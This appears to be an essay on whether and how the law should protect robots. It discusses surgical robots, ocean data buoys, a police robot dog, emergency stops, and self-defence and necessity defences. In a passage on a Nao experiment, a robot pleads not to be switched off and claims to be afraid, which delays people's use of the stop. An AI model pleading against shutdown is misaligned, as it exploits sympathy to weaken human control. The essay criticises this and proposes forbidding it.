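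The most commonly cited copy is dated 2012 and comes from a personal WordPress blog, not an official source. Its name probably comes from a project the South Korean government announced in March 2007, when the commerce ministry set up a small group, including a science-fiction writer, to draft an ethics charter for robots. According to the Korean press, the group's draft described robots as friends and helpers that obey people and must not harm them. Users were to respect robots and not misuse them or modify them illegally, but the draft gave robots no right to exist.

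The government does not appear to have formally adopted that draft either. South Korea's 2008 law on intelligent robots does provide for a charter, which it treats as a code of conduct for the people who develop, make and use robots. That provision, Article 18, is still in the law (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2025). The enforcement decree has one article on the charter's content and another on a robot ethics advisory committee (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2024).

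The right to exist without fear of injury has therefore never had legal force in South Korea. None of the headings in the 2008 law or its decree mentions rights for robots. The later provisions on safety certification and insurance protect people a robot might hit.

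## Protecting robots for their work in medicine, science and dangerous places

The law could protect robots because people depend on their work. A patient in the middle of an operation needs the surgical robot to keep working, and people who live on a coast rely on buoys that help warn them of tsunamis. This reason for protecting robots applies whether or not they can feel anything, and whether or not mistreating them makes people cruel.

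People who lose a robot's service often don't own the robot. If someone breaks a hospital's only surgical robot, the hospital can sue, but the patients whose operations it postpones usually can't. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship lost the use of it. The US Supreme Court rejected the charterer's claim because the company didn't own the ship. If the law ignores losses like these, it may not do enough to deter people from damaging robots.

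Criminal law already takes some account of the work a robot does. In Pennsylvania, a vandal who intentionally causes a substantial interruption of a public service, such as transport or the water supply, commits a felony even if the damage costs little to repair. A tsunami buoy might well count as part of a public service, but a food delivery robot probably would not.

The value of these services is also a poor reason to protect robots in particular. The da Vinci surgical robot copies the movements of a surgeon's hands, and a moored buoy stays in place and takes measurements, so neither has much independence from people. If the aim is to prevent the loss of useful services, that lack of independence doesn't matter, and there is no reason to protect a surgical robot more than an equally useful MRI scanner.

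### How much surgical robots help

The American company Intuitive had 12,094 of its da Vinci surgical robots installed worldwide at the end of September 2026, 12% more than a year earlier (Intuitive, 2026). Surgeons used them for more than 3.1 million operations in 2025, according to Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026). That is roughly 300 operations per robot, so having one out of use for a month affects about 25 patients.

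These figures show how often surgeons use the robot, but not what patients would lose without it. To measure that, researchers have to randomly assign patients to surgery with or without a robot, and the results of these trials vary by operation.

The RACER-Knee trial tested another robot, Stryker's Mako, which has an arm that the surgeon controls and that helps to position the instruments for a knee replacement. The trial involved 339 patients, 33 surgeons and 10 British hospitals, according to the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes*. Neither the patients nor the people who assessed them knew which patients had had robotic surgery. A year after surgery, the researchers asked patients how aware they were of their artificial knee in daily life, and found no meaningful difference between those treated with the robot and those treated without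 it. Omnicuris' *RACER Knee Trial Robotic vs Conventional Total Knee Replacement* (2026) gives the average scores as 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without it, on a scale where higher is better.

The robot placed the new joint more precisely, but patients felt no benefit from this within the year. Robotic operations took 10.5 minutes longer on average and cost about £950 more, but were not linked to an increase in serious complications. According to the University of Warwick, Stryker paid the extra costs of the robotic surgery but took no part in the analysis, and the researchers will follow the patients for ten years in case a difference appears later.

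Surgeons removing rectal cancer have more to gain from a robot because they work deep in the pelvis, where there is little room to turn an instrument. The REAL trial compared robotic surgery with conventional keyhole surgery in 1,171 patients at 11 Chinese centres. Within three years, the cancer had come back in or near the pelvis in 1.6% of the robotic group and 4.0% of the conventional keyhole group, according to the European Society of Coloproctology's summary, *Robotic vs Laparoscopic Surgery for Middle and Low Rectal Cancer* (2026). On those figures, using a robot would prevent one such recurrence for about every 42 patients.

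Patients in the robotic group also had better bladder and bowel function in the first months after surgery. The difference in overall survival after three years, 94.7% against 93.0%, could be due to chance.

An earlier trial of robotic surgery for rectal cancer, ROLARR, had found no clear advantage. It involved 471 patients in 10 countries and measured how often surgeons had to switch from keyhole to open surgery. *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?* reports that they did so in 8.1% of robotic operations and 12.2% of conventional ones, a difference that was not statistically significant, and that robotic surgery cost about $1,100 more. ROLARR was smaller than REAL, and *Robot-assisted radical surgery for colorectal cancer* notes that its surgeons varied in their experience with robots. REAL also took only patients with tumours in the middle or lower rectum, where a robot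 should help most.

A hospital that loses the robot it uses for knee surgery for a month can operate by hand, and its patients will probably do just as well, at least in the first year. If it loses the robot it uses to operate on low rectal cancers, a few patients may be worse off. A statute that protected "surgical robots" as a class because of their medical benefits would treat these two losses as equal.

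### When a surgical robot fails during an operation

A da Vinci surgical robot can't finish an operation by itself and doesn't need to, because a full surgical team is in the room. The surgeon sits at a console a few steps from the patient and controls instruments that the robot's arms hold inside the body through small incisions. When the robot detects a fault, it normally holds its arms still. Staff can clear some faults in moments, but for others they have to restart the system while the patient is under anaesthetic.

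If the restart fails, an assistant at the bedside releases any instrument gripping tissue, takes the instruments out and moves the arms away. The surgeon then carries on with ordinary keyhole instruments or makes a larger cut. For most patients this means longer under anaesthetic and perhaps a bigger wound that heals more slowly. The failure is far more dangerous if the patient is bleeding when the arms stop.

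In "Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery" (2016), Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration had received between 2000 and 2013. The reports included 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. In about a tenth of the cases, the surgical team interrupted the operation to restart the robot, switch to another method or postpone the surgery. Surgeons performed well over a million robotic operations in those years, so reported failures were rare, but hospitals don't report every failure. A report of a death also doesn't prove that the robot caused it.

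If a surgical robot fails during an operation and cannot be restarted, the patient gets roughly the same surgery as the comparison groups in the trials, but with a delay and the risk of changing methods partway through. Hospitals therefore need surgeons who can operate without the robot. That safeguard could weaken as surgeons train more on robots and less on the alternatives.

A law against attacking surgical robots would do little for these patients. Strangers rarely have the chance to attack a robot in an operating theatre, and the reported problems were mostly things like broken instruments and system errors. Rules on testing, repair and backup equipment would help more, and so might rules about the limits makers set on how often hospitals can reuse an instrument.

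### Data buoys and tuna boats

Ocean instruments are a better case for a protection law because people damage them far from any witness. Governments and research institutes keep anchored and drifting buoys at sea to measure wind, air pressure, waves and water temperature. The most robot-like devices of this kind are the roughly 4,000 Argo floats, which sink as deep as 2,000 metres, measure temperature and salinity on the way up and send the data by satellite before diving again.

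A tsunami buoy works with a pressure sensor on the sea floor, which in effect weighs the water above it. A tsunami may be only a few centimetres high in the open ocean, but the sensor can still detect its extra weight as it passes. The sensor sends a sound signal to the buoy, which relays the reading to a warning centre by satellite. The centre will usually have already issued a first warning based on the earthquake. The buoy's reading shows whether there is a dangerous wave, so officials can extend the warning or call it off.

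Fishing boats come to these buoys because tuna gather around them. Crews set nets around a buoy or tie their boat to it, and their gear can catch on its mooring. Some crews cut the anchor line, which sets the buoy adrift. The World Meteorological Organization and the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission have concluded that such damage is a significant problem in the Pacific and worldwide, according to the *Conservation and Management Measure Prohibiting Fishing on Data Buoys* (2009). The measure comes from the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, the international body that manages tuna fishing in that part of the ocean.

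Every weather forecast starts from an estimate of current conditions in the air and sea. When a buoy stops reporting, forecasters must rely on satellites, ships and other buoys. Satellites cover the surface well, but they can't measure water temperature a hundred metres down, which matters for predicting El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts weather around the world. Losing one buoy from a dense network makes a forecast slightly worse, but a tsunami buoy may be the only one between an earthquake zone and a particular coast. Without it, officials may have to keep people out of their homes for hours longer to be safe.

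A ban on damaging buoys doesn't protect them from neglect, which can do as much harm as fishing boats do. By early 2014 the buoys along the Pacific equator that track El Niño were returning only about 40% of their data, mainly because the American ocean agency, NOAA, had retired the ship that serviced them.

### The Pacific tuna commission's rule

The commission's measure, CMM 2009-05, requires each member to bar its fishing vessels from fishing within one nautical mile of a data buoy on the region's high seas. Vessels also may not "interact" with a buoy, for example by putting a net around it, tying up to it or cutting its anchor line. They may take one aboard only if its owner, or the member responsible for it, asks or authorises them to.

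The United States had proposed the rule under a different title, WCPFC's *Conservation and Management Measure on Damage to Data Buoys by Fishing Vessels* (2009). The final title refers to fishing instead of damage, and the one-mile limit makes the rule much easier to enforce. An official can show that a boat was too close by using the positions of the boat and the buoy, and the commission already tracks fishing vessels by satellite. Proving damage would require evidence of who did what to a buoy in the middle of the Pacific.

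A breach of the one-mile rule or the ban on interference counts as a serious violation under the commission's founding treaty. The rules for accidents are more lenient. A crew whose gear gets tangled in a buoy must free it with as little damage as possible, and members are only encouraged to make crews report what happened. Authorised research vessels may fish closer than a mile if they don't touch the buoy. The entry *CMM 2009-05 01, 03, 05* in WCPFC's online database still lists the main provisions as active.

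The definition is the most useful part for someone drafting a law on robots. It covers floating devices that governments or recognised scientific organisations deploy to collect environmental data, and excludes devices deployed for fishing. Tuna fleets also use electronic buoys, to find the floating rafts they put out to attract fish. Two buoys with similar electronics can therefore have different protection, depending on who deployed them and why.

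The rule was easier to pass because it also served the commission's ordinary purpose of conserving fish. WCPFC noted when it adopted the measure that less fishing around buoys may mean fewer young bigeye and yellowfin tuna die. Few robots will have a second group of supporters with its own reason to want them protected.

The measure has no exception for a crew in distress that ties up to a buoy to stay alive. Presumably no country would punish sailors for that, but a statute written for machines closer to land should make such an exception explicit.

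### A worked example

Suppose a fishing crew cuts the mooring of a tsunami buoy, and the buoy's owner takes six months to replace it. The figures in this example are assumptions, chosen to show how the comparison works.

A new buoy with its instruments costs $300,000, and installing it by ship costs another $200,000. Each year there is a 1 in 20 chance of an earthquake after which this buoy's reading would let officials cancel a $60 million evacuation. Over six months the chance is about 1 in 40, so losing the service for that long has an expected cost of $1.5 million. If other buoys nearby would give officials the same answer nine times out of ten, the expected cost falls to $150,000.

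| Assumed loss | Isolated buoy | Buoy with close neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Buoy and instruments | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Ship time | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected cost of lost service | $1,500,000 | $150,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,000,000** | **$650,000** |

The crew did the same thing to the same kind of buoy in both cases, but the lost service is worth three times as much as the device in one and less than a third as much in the other. The $60 million figure is plausible, since a false tsunami alarm in 1986 cost Hawaii tens of millions of dollars. But the example leaves out deaths from a late warning, which could make the service worth much more, and a different guess about the earthquake would also change the result.

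A court that graded the offence by the service lost would need an estimate like this in every case, and would punish the crew according to facts they probably didn't know, such as whether the next buoy was working. It is simpler to decide in advance which devices are important enough to protect, as the tuna commission did. Compensation is different, because someone has to bear the loss whatever the crew knew. But courts tend to limit compensation to the owner's losses, partly because cutting a single rope could otherwise bankrupt a fisherman.

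### Space probes and the Moon

International law protects a probe on the Moon or another planet mainly as property. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Its owner still owns it after it lands, and no rule lets a finder keep it on the grounds that it stopped working decades ago. In 1993 the video game designer Richard Garriott bought the Soviet rover Lunokhod 2 at an auction in New York for $68,500. The rover had been on the Moon for twenty years and remains there today.

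The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space, so owning a rover doesn't give anyone ownership of the ground beneath it. Countries must act with "due regard" for each other's interests, and consult before starting activities that they expect to interfere harmfully with another country's. The treaty sets no minimum distance that visitors must keep from a rover.

A spacecraft can damage another machine just by landing near it. In 1969 the Apollo 12 astronauts landed within walking distance of Surveyor 3, an American probe that had been on the Moon for two and a half years, and brought pieces of it home. Engineers found that dust from the astronauts' landing had sandblasted the probe. In 2011 NASA therefore recommended that other missions land at least two kilometres from the Apollo landing sites. The One Small Step Act, an American law of 2020, makes NASA require its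 partners in lunar missions to follow such recommendations.

More than 50 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon. The signatories intend to preserve historically significant landing sites, including those where robots landed. The Accords are not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has joined them.

People protect most of these machines for their historical value, as a museum would protect a steam engine. A robot that no longer works usually provides no service that an attacker could interrupt. Lunokhod 2, which stopped working in 1973, is a partial exception because it carries a reflector that needs no power. Scientists still bounce lasers off it to measure the distance to the Moon.

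### Estrada's argument from social role

Daniel Estrada, a philosopher at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, thinks robots on the street need protection from bullying because of the roles they fill. He takes this view in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2017), even though he finds it implausible that delivery robots can suffer in a way that matters morally and accepts that they are far from being persons.

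Estrada begins with a 1947 lecture in which the mathematician Alan Turing complained that people forgive a human mathematician's blunders but would show a machine no mercy for the same mistakes. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. Estrada takes this as a general principle that people should judge a machine by the standards they already apply to a human who does the same task. Breaking the principle isn't always wrong. Society may want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers, for example, but it should recognize that it is using two standards and have a reason for it.

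Estrada applies the principle to service robots using the law of agency, which the legal theorists Samir Chopra and Laurence White had suggested applying to software. An agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, as a lawyer acts for a client. What an agent may do depends on the job and on how faithfully the agent serves the principal. Estrada would judge a delivery robot by the same criteria. If a human courier may use the sidewalk to bring someone lunch, a city that bans the robot should give a reason related to the task, such as the space the robot takes up.

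He rejects the comparison between service robots and guide dogs. Dogs can suffer, and they help disabled people reach places they otherwise couldn't, whereas delivery robots help technology companies serve their customers.

The principle of fair play is a better argument for giving robots access to the sidewalk than for protecting them from attack. The law protects a courier from being beaten because he is a person, even on his day off. Judging fairly how well a robot delivers lunch doesn't show that anyone owes it the same protection. Estrada says the legal proposal needs fuller treatment than he gives it.

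A more modest use of his idea would be to let a robot's role make an existing offence more serious. Many American states punish an assault more heavily if the victim is a nurse or firefighter at work, because the attack also harms the people who need them. A legislature could similarly treat damage to a robot as more serious if it was carrying blood to a hospital, and apply ordinary vandalism law if it was carrying lunch. Carolyn Marvin, the retired professor who blocks delivery robots in Philadelphia, would dispute that their role deserves any protection, and a legislature would have to answer her before adding delivery robots to the protected roles.

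Protection by role also does not protect a robot from its own operator. A client can generally dismiss a lawyer at any time, and by the same reasoning a delivery company could retire a robot once a cheaper one was available. Estrada sees a way past this limit, in which a robot might first supervise other robots and eventually act as its own principal. The robot would then be a full legal agent, and giving it that status would need a much stronger justification than the usefulness of its deliveries.

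### Robots that are useful because they can be lost

On 6 March 2024, a man in Barnstable, Massachusetts, fired a rifle at police officers and barricaded himself in a house. The state police bomb squad sent in two tracked robots and Roscoe, a Spot robot dog made by Boston Dynamics. A trooper steered Roscoe by remote control through the upper floors and then into the basement, where the man came out of a bedroom with his rifle and knocked the robot over.

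The man started up the stairs, apparently unaware that a Spot can stand back up. When he saw Roscoe climbing behind him, he knocked it down again and disabled it with three shots. He then shot at one of the other robots and hit a swimming pool. Police used tear gas, and he surrendered shortly afterwards, according to Massachusetts State Police's *MSP Robot Dog 'Roscoe' Takes Bullets for His Human Law Enforcement Partners* (2024).

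The police believe that using Roscoe meant they didn't have to send in an officer or a real dog at that stage, and that it may have prevented an exchange of gunfire. Nobody can know what the man would have done if an officer had opened the basement door, but he had already shot at officers that day. Boston Dynamics said it was the first time anyone had shot a Spot. Fortune's *Robot dog company celebrates its first shooting* (2024), an Associated Press report, quotes the company as saying, "We are relieved that the only casualty that day was our robot."

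Roscoe was worth sending because the police could accept losing it. The same is true of robots that approach suspected bombs or enter burning buildings and damaged nuclear reactors. If the law required operators to keep every robot safe, a commander would have to justify sending one through the basement door, and might send a person instead or wait while a hostage bled. Even a duty with an exception for emergencies could lead to deaths if the commander had to stop and consider whether the exception applied.

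Strangers should not be allowed to destroy such robots, even though they are expendable. The man who shot Roscoe cut off the officers' view of the basement while he was armed and they were looking for him, so a heavier penalty for attacking a rescue or police robot at work would protect the people who rely on it. The police still need to be free to risk the robot. An offence of damaging a robot without its operator's consent would punish the gunman but not the trooper operating the robot.

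This works only as long as the robot is just a tool. If Roscoe had interests, the police would have to weigh them before sending it in, as they presumably do with a real dog. They might still send it because a human life was at stake, but they could no longer treat its loss as only an equipment cost.

Operators already have reasons to be careful with useful robots. The Massachusetts bomb squad had two Spot robots, and after losing Roscoe it would have had only one to send into the next siege until a replacement arrived. A commander is better placed than a legislature to decide whether a particular danger justifies that loss. But operators can also value a robot too highly. In *Wired for War* (2009), P. W. Singer, who writes about military technology, describes a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot.

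## When a person may stop, damage or destroy a robot

A law that protects robots could make people hesitate to stop or break a dangerous one, so it has to state when they may do so. Other laws already cover part of this. Machine safety rules deal with switching a robot off, and the defences of self-defence and necessity can excuse someone who hits it.

### The emergency stop

An emergency stop lets a person halt a machine at once. On factory machines it is usually a red button on a yellow background. Under the international standard ISO 13850, a single human action must trigger the stop, and the stop must override every other function in every operating mode. The machine either loses power immediately or brakes under control and then loses power.

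The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, requires most machines, including most robots, to have an emergency stop. In January 2027 it is due to replace a 2006 directive that has similar rules. The control must be easy to see and quick to reach, and it must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. The machine must then stay stopped until someone deliberately releases the control, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Makers may omit the control from hand-held machines and from machines where it would not reduce the risk.

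The condition about new risks is important for robots because a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on the person beside it, and an arm that freezes may go on crushing a hand. The regulation therefore allows the emergency stop to trigger a protective movement, such as opening a gripper. It also treats the stop as a back-up, so a maker can't sell a dangerous machine and rely on people to press the button in time.

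A law protecting robots shouldn't penalise anyone for using an emergency stop, even if there was no danger. Suppose stopping a delivery robot needlessly costs its operator $20, and the injury a stop might prevent would cost $20,000. Pressing the button is worthwhile whenever the chance of injury is above 1 in 1,000. If people pressed it at exactly that level of risk, 999 out of 1,000 presses would be unnecessary. A penalty for unnecessary presses would fall almost entirely on people who had used the button sensibly, and it might make others wait too long to press it.

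Stopping a robot also causes none of the losses that a protection law is meant to prevent, as long as the robot saves its memory properly. If pressing the stop button can erase a robot's memory, its maker should correct the design.

Some people will press the button out of malice. Someone who halts a surgical robot to hurt the patient commits an offence against the patient, and prosecutors can charge him without a robot law. A protester who stops delivery robots all afternoon, much as Carolyn Marvin blocks them, raises a question about obstruction and free speech. If a legislature wants to punish such protesters, it should use an obstruction law that requires proof that the person knew nobody was in danger. Laws on false fire alarms commonly require similar proof.

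### Self-defence, element by element

A pedestrian may find no stop button on a robot, or have no time to look for one. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) sets out how American law would treat a person who uses force instead. It describes each case by the threat, the protector and the person protected. It analyses the case of a human defending himself against a robot, and treats this as a special case of self-defence against property.

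The person must reasonably believe that there is a threat. The belief can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong, because the law allows for how little someone could know at the time. Courts also consider the person's past, including any history of abuse, so a belief can count as reasonable even if an onlooker would not have shared it.

The harm must be *imminent*, meaning happening or about to happen. Li Gordon-Washington, the woman in Philadelphia who kicked an Uber robot after it ran into her from behind, would meet this requirement if she reasonably thought the robot was about to hit her again. If the robot had clearly stopped, the danger was over and her kick would be retaliation, though a prosecutor would be very unlikely to charge her for a reflex that did no damage.

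The harm must also be physical. American courts have not accepted an invasion of privacy as grounds for self-defence, so a robot's camera doesn't justify hitting it.

Finally, the response must be *proportionate*. Between humans, a punch does not generally justify a lethal response. Zhu and colleagues point out that a robot is property and lacks a person's right to self-preservation, so a smaller threat can justify destroying it. They recommend that robotics companies advertise that a person's physical safety always comes before the robot's, even if the robot is destroyed. People would then know that they may act, and might be less afraid of robots.

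The reasonable-belief requirement is the hardest to apply to robots. In *Rowe v. United States* (1896), Rowe kicked a man and then stepped back, and the man attacked him with a knife. The US Supreme Court held that stepping back had restored Rowe's right to defend himself, because people understand the gesture as leaving a fight. Robots have no gesture that strangers would understand in this way. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the standard for justified self-defence should be lower against a robot than against a human.

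They give three examples in which a robot follows sensible design rules and still frightens someone:

- A robot follows a person walking home alone at night, quietly and at a constant distance, then speeds up to pass.
- A robot at a bus stop tries to stay in the middle of a person's view so that its movements are easy to follow. The person, who is trying to read the bus numbers, grows afraid of its fixed attention.
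- A robot with legs bumps into someone at a blind corner and switches to a "safe mode" in which it sits down. The person finds the movement unpredictable and feels unsafe.

Zhu and colleagues think self-defence would be justified in each case once the robot was close enough. That is plausible for the walk home, where the person hears something accelerate behind them but can't see it. It is doubtful at the bus stop, because an unsettling stare isn't physical harm, and the person would have to explain what they thought the robot was about to do. The collision at the corner might excuse a shove, but a court could well find it unreasonable to smash a robot that had just sat down.

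They also go too far in warning that "any perception of threat" could justify destroying a robot. The threat must still be one that a reasonable person would perceive, and the force must be proportionate to it. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, described a stricter test in an interview with GE. Under it, a person must weigh in a split second a drone's value against the possible harm, and may damage the drone only if the two are roughly comparable. He drew the odd conclusion that people have less right to damage a drone that looks fancier.

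The two positions differ most over minor injuries. The price of a robot doesn't matter when a child's life is at risk, but the risk of a bruised foot hardly justifies wrecking a $10,000 machine when a push would move it away. A law that puts human safety first can still require people to use no more force than they reasonably think they need.

### Necessity

American self-defence statutes usually speak of force against another person. A court might therefore treat the breaking of a robot as a case of necessity, the defence for damaging property to prevent a greater harm. The Model Penal Code, a model text that many states have drawn on, sets out these elements:

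1. The person believes that the act is necessary to avoid a harm to himself or someone else.
2. That harm is greater than the one the offence exists to prevent, which here is damage to property.
3. The legislature has not ruled out the defence for the situation.
4. If the person recklessly or negligently brought about the danger, he may lose the defence to a charge that requires only recklessness or negligence.

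Many courts also require that the danger was imminent and that the person had no reasonable lawful alternative. Someone who could have pressed a stop button or stepped aside may not meet the last requirement.

Necessity covers some cases that self-defence doesn't, such as when a paramedic throws a stalled delivery robot off a narrow stairway to get a stretcher past. The robot isn't attacking anyone, but moving it could save the patient.

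The choice of defence can also determine who pays. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the waves drove the ship against it. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay for the damage. By the same reasoning, a person who damages a harmless robot to save himself may owe its owner compensation, even if he committed no crime. Someone who breaks a robot that is attacking him usually has a stronger case for owing nothing.

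German civil law explicitly distinguishes between a thing that is causing a danger and one that is uninvolved. A person may damage the thing causing the danger if the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger, and he has to pay compensation only if the danger was his fault. He may damage an uninvolved thing only to prevent a much greater harm, and its owner can claim compensation. A legislature could copy these rules into a robot statute and avoid arguments over whether a machine can "attack" anyone.

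### The child against the wall

Suppose a woman hears a scream and sees a delivery robot pressing a six-year-old boy against a wall, its wheels still turning. She tries to pull it back, but it is too heavy, and she can't find a stop button. She hits it with a brick until it stops, which destroys a machine worth $10,000.

She has a defence, whatever the court calls it. Her belief was correct, the boy was already being hurt, and she had tried something milder first. The law lets people defend others as well as themselves. Her response was proportionate because serious injury to a child outweighs the loss of a robot. But if she had dragged the boy free and then gone back to smash the robot's cameras, the danger would have passed and she could be liable for breaking them.

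Now suppose the boy only appeared to be in danger. He had squeezed behind a parked robot during a game and was screaming at his sister. The robot's motors were off, but a cooling fan was humming, and from behind, the woman could not tell that it wasn't pushing him. She pulled at it, failed to move it and broke it with the brick.

She would probably still have a defence, because a reasonable person who saw and heard the same things could have made the same mistake. The court would compare the damage with the danger she reasonably believed existed. If it used the real danger, which was zero, every mistaken rescuer would fail the proportionality test and the allowance for reasonable mistakes would be useless.

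Her belief would be unreasonable if the boy's father were standing beside the robot, laughing, and told her that it was switched off. In most American states, her defence would then fail or be much weaker. Under English criminal law, a person who acts in self-defence or to protect someone else may rely on an honest belief even if it was unreasonable, but in an English civil claim for damages the mistake must be reasonable.

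Her defence can fail even if her mistake was reasonable, because her response must also be proportionate to the danger as she saw it. If she thought only that the robot had trapped the boy's coat, she could have freed the coat or lifted him out of it, so destroying the robot would be excessive.

When the woman's mistake is reasonable, neither she nor the robot's operator has done anything wrong, but one of them must bear the $10,000 loss. There is a good case for leaving it with the operator, which chose to put the robot among strangers, can insure against damage, and can fit a light that shows when the motors are off. If rescuers had to pay for reasonable mistakes, some would stop to check before acting, and in the first version of the case that delay would harm the boy.

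### Spying and trespass

In *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*, Froomkin and Colangelo (2015) say little about physical attacks by robots, because they think it obvious that people may use force in most such cases. They concentrate on robots that trespass or that people suspect of spying. Such a suspicion may be wrong but still reasonable in law.

Froomkin and Colangelo argue that people should have quite broad rights to defend their privacy themselves, according to *A. Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo on “Self-Defense Against Robots”*, the University of Miami School of Law's summary of their paper. They also identify seven problems in existing law, all of which involve uncertainty, usually about what a robot can or will do. They propose banning armed robots and requiring robots to give clearer notice of their capabilities. In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, they write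 that marking drones to show their capabilities would calm understandable fears of spying.

Other lawyers think existing law is less permissive. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?*, said that the law of civil wrongs "frowns on self-help". He thought a person would probably need to face a physical threat to themselves, someone else or perhaps property before they could destroy a drone without risking a legal claim.

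A California small-claims court was similarly strict when a man had his son shoot down a neighbour's drone. The two sides disagreed about whose land the drone was over, but the judge found the shooting unreasonable wherever it had been. Froomkin and Colangelo think the drone's location should matter.

The case for clearer markings on robots is stronger than the case for a broad right to self-help. A person who suspects a robot of filming her can usually cover the lens, walk away or complain to the operator, and these responses do little harm if she is wrong. If the law let her smash it on suspicion, almost any delivery robot would be a legitimate target, since they all carry cameras. Shooting at a drone also endangers anyone underneath.

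### Saving a robot or a human

Self-defence and necessity allow people to break a robot. In *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, the criminal lawyer Mamak (2021) asks which of the two a person should sacrifice when only one can be saved, and argues that people must sometimes break the robot.

Mamak finds that theories of moral status differ on whether a human's safety should come before a robot's. Kant's theory favours the human, because it holds that people owe direct duties only to other people. The view that moral status arises from relationships probably does too, since humans are the source of the relationships. Some environmental ethicists refuse to rank humans above everything else. Mamak mentions that environmental ethicists were uncertain about a Cincinnati zookeeper's decision to kill a gorilla in 2016 to protect a three-year-old boy.

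Theories based on a being's capacities are the hardest to reconcile with always putting humans first. They favour the human over a robot with the mind of an insect. But if a robot had the same relevant capacities as a person, preferring the human might be discrimination, and if it had greater ones, the robot might come first. Mamak accepts that this is extremely speculative.

Mamak thinks the law already requires people to sacrifice a robot if that is necessary to save a human. Article 162 of the Polish Criminal Code makes it an offence, punishable by up to three years in prison, to leave someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury without help. Danger to himself or another person excuses a bystander from helping, but danger to property does not. Mamak gives the example of someone on fire and a witness whose expensive coat is the only thing that could smother the flames. The witness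 must use the coat, and Mamak applies the same reasoning to a robot.

Most American states and England impose no general duty to rescue strangers, so a bystander there who keeps his robot dog out of a flooded river while a stranger drowns may commit no crime. In those places, a law protecting robots could make matters worse only if it made rescuers fear punishment. But in countries like Poland, which impose a duty to rescue, such a law could put people under contradictory duties if it had no exception for rescue.

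Mamak also considers a bystander who mistakes a humanlike robot for a person and saves it, letting a human die. The bystander might commit no offence, because criminal responsibility depends on what the bystander believed. Mamak therefore recommends that humanoid robots be easy to recognise from a distance, for instance by a light or an object on the head. He would limit this to places where confusion is dangerous, such as roads, and exempt robots that stay in the home. He also recommends that robots signal to self-driving cars that they are not human. Mamak concludes that the human's life comes first, however endearing or lifelike the robot is.

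### Would people hesitate?

Mamak's concern comes from an experiment by Nijssen and colleagues (2019). Participants read about a group of people in danger of death or serious injury, whom they could save by sacrificing one individual who would otherwise be unharmed. That individual was a human, a humanlike robot or a machine-like robot, and some participants first read a story that gave the robot thoughts and feelings. Participants who attributed feelings to a robot were less likely to sacrifice it.

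This result doesn't show that most people would let a group die to save a robot. The dilemmas were hypothetical, and a small drop in willingness to sacrifice the robot would be enough to produce it. Mamak overstates the legal risk when he writes that someone who hesitated in real life would commit a crime. The offence is failing to help, and a person who pauses for two seconds and then acts has helped. But if a robot was crushing someone, that person could die during the pause.

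Horstmann and colleagues (2018) had 85 participants each spend time with Nao, a small humanoid robot, which behaved either sociably or like a plain machine. Afterwards the experimenter told participants that they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot then played a plea not to be switched off and claimed to be afraid.

Thirteen of the 43 (about 30%) left the robot on. Some said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Those who switched it off despite the plea took about twice as long on average as people who had heard no plea. People hesitated longest when the robot had earlier behaved like a plain machine. Horstmann and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that the robot's sudden show of emotion clashed with the impression people had formed of it.

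Leaving the robot on in this experiment endangered nobody and was perhaps polite, since the experimenter had presented switching it off as optional. The 30% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people would leave a robot on if it were hurting a child.

The delay is more worrying, because an emergency stop is only useful if people press it quickly. A legislature could address this with a simple rule that forbids makers to program robots to plead, argue or display distress when someone reaches for the stop. People could still feel sorry for a robot, but its maker could not exploit their sympathy when hesitation is most dangerous.

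### Emergency crews and driverless cars

In January 2023, San Francisco firefighters smashed the front window of a Cruise robotaxi to stop it from driving over their hoses, after trying other ways to stop it. Robots now obstruct emergency crews often enough that governments have written rules about it.

On 8 July 2026, the US road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. NHTSA did not accept that such scenes are rare exceptions that excuse a developer, and noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can be fined or even jailed.

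The letter is not binding. Fischer (2026) notes in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that the letter names no company and sets no performance standard, though NHTSA threatened to use its existing enforcement powers. Representative Kevin Mullin of California has introduced a federal bill that would require an emergency hotline and minimum standards for cooperating with emergency crews. The bill is unlikely to progress in the current Congress, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

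California already has binding rules, the first of which is a statute, AB 1777, that took effect on 1 July 2026. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, it requires manufacturers of driverless cars to answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds and to fit each car with a two-way voice link. The remote operator must be able to immobilise the car or have it move as emergency workers direct. Officials can also declare an area off limits, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

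If a car has a manual override, such as controls that let someone inside drive it, AB 1777 requires the manufacturer to give police and firefighters access to the override in an emergency and to train them to use it. The statute exempts heavy commercial trucks from the voice link and override rules.

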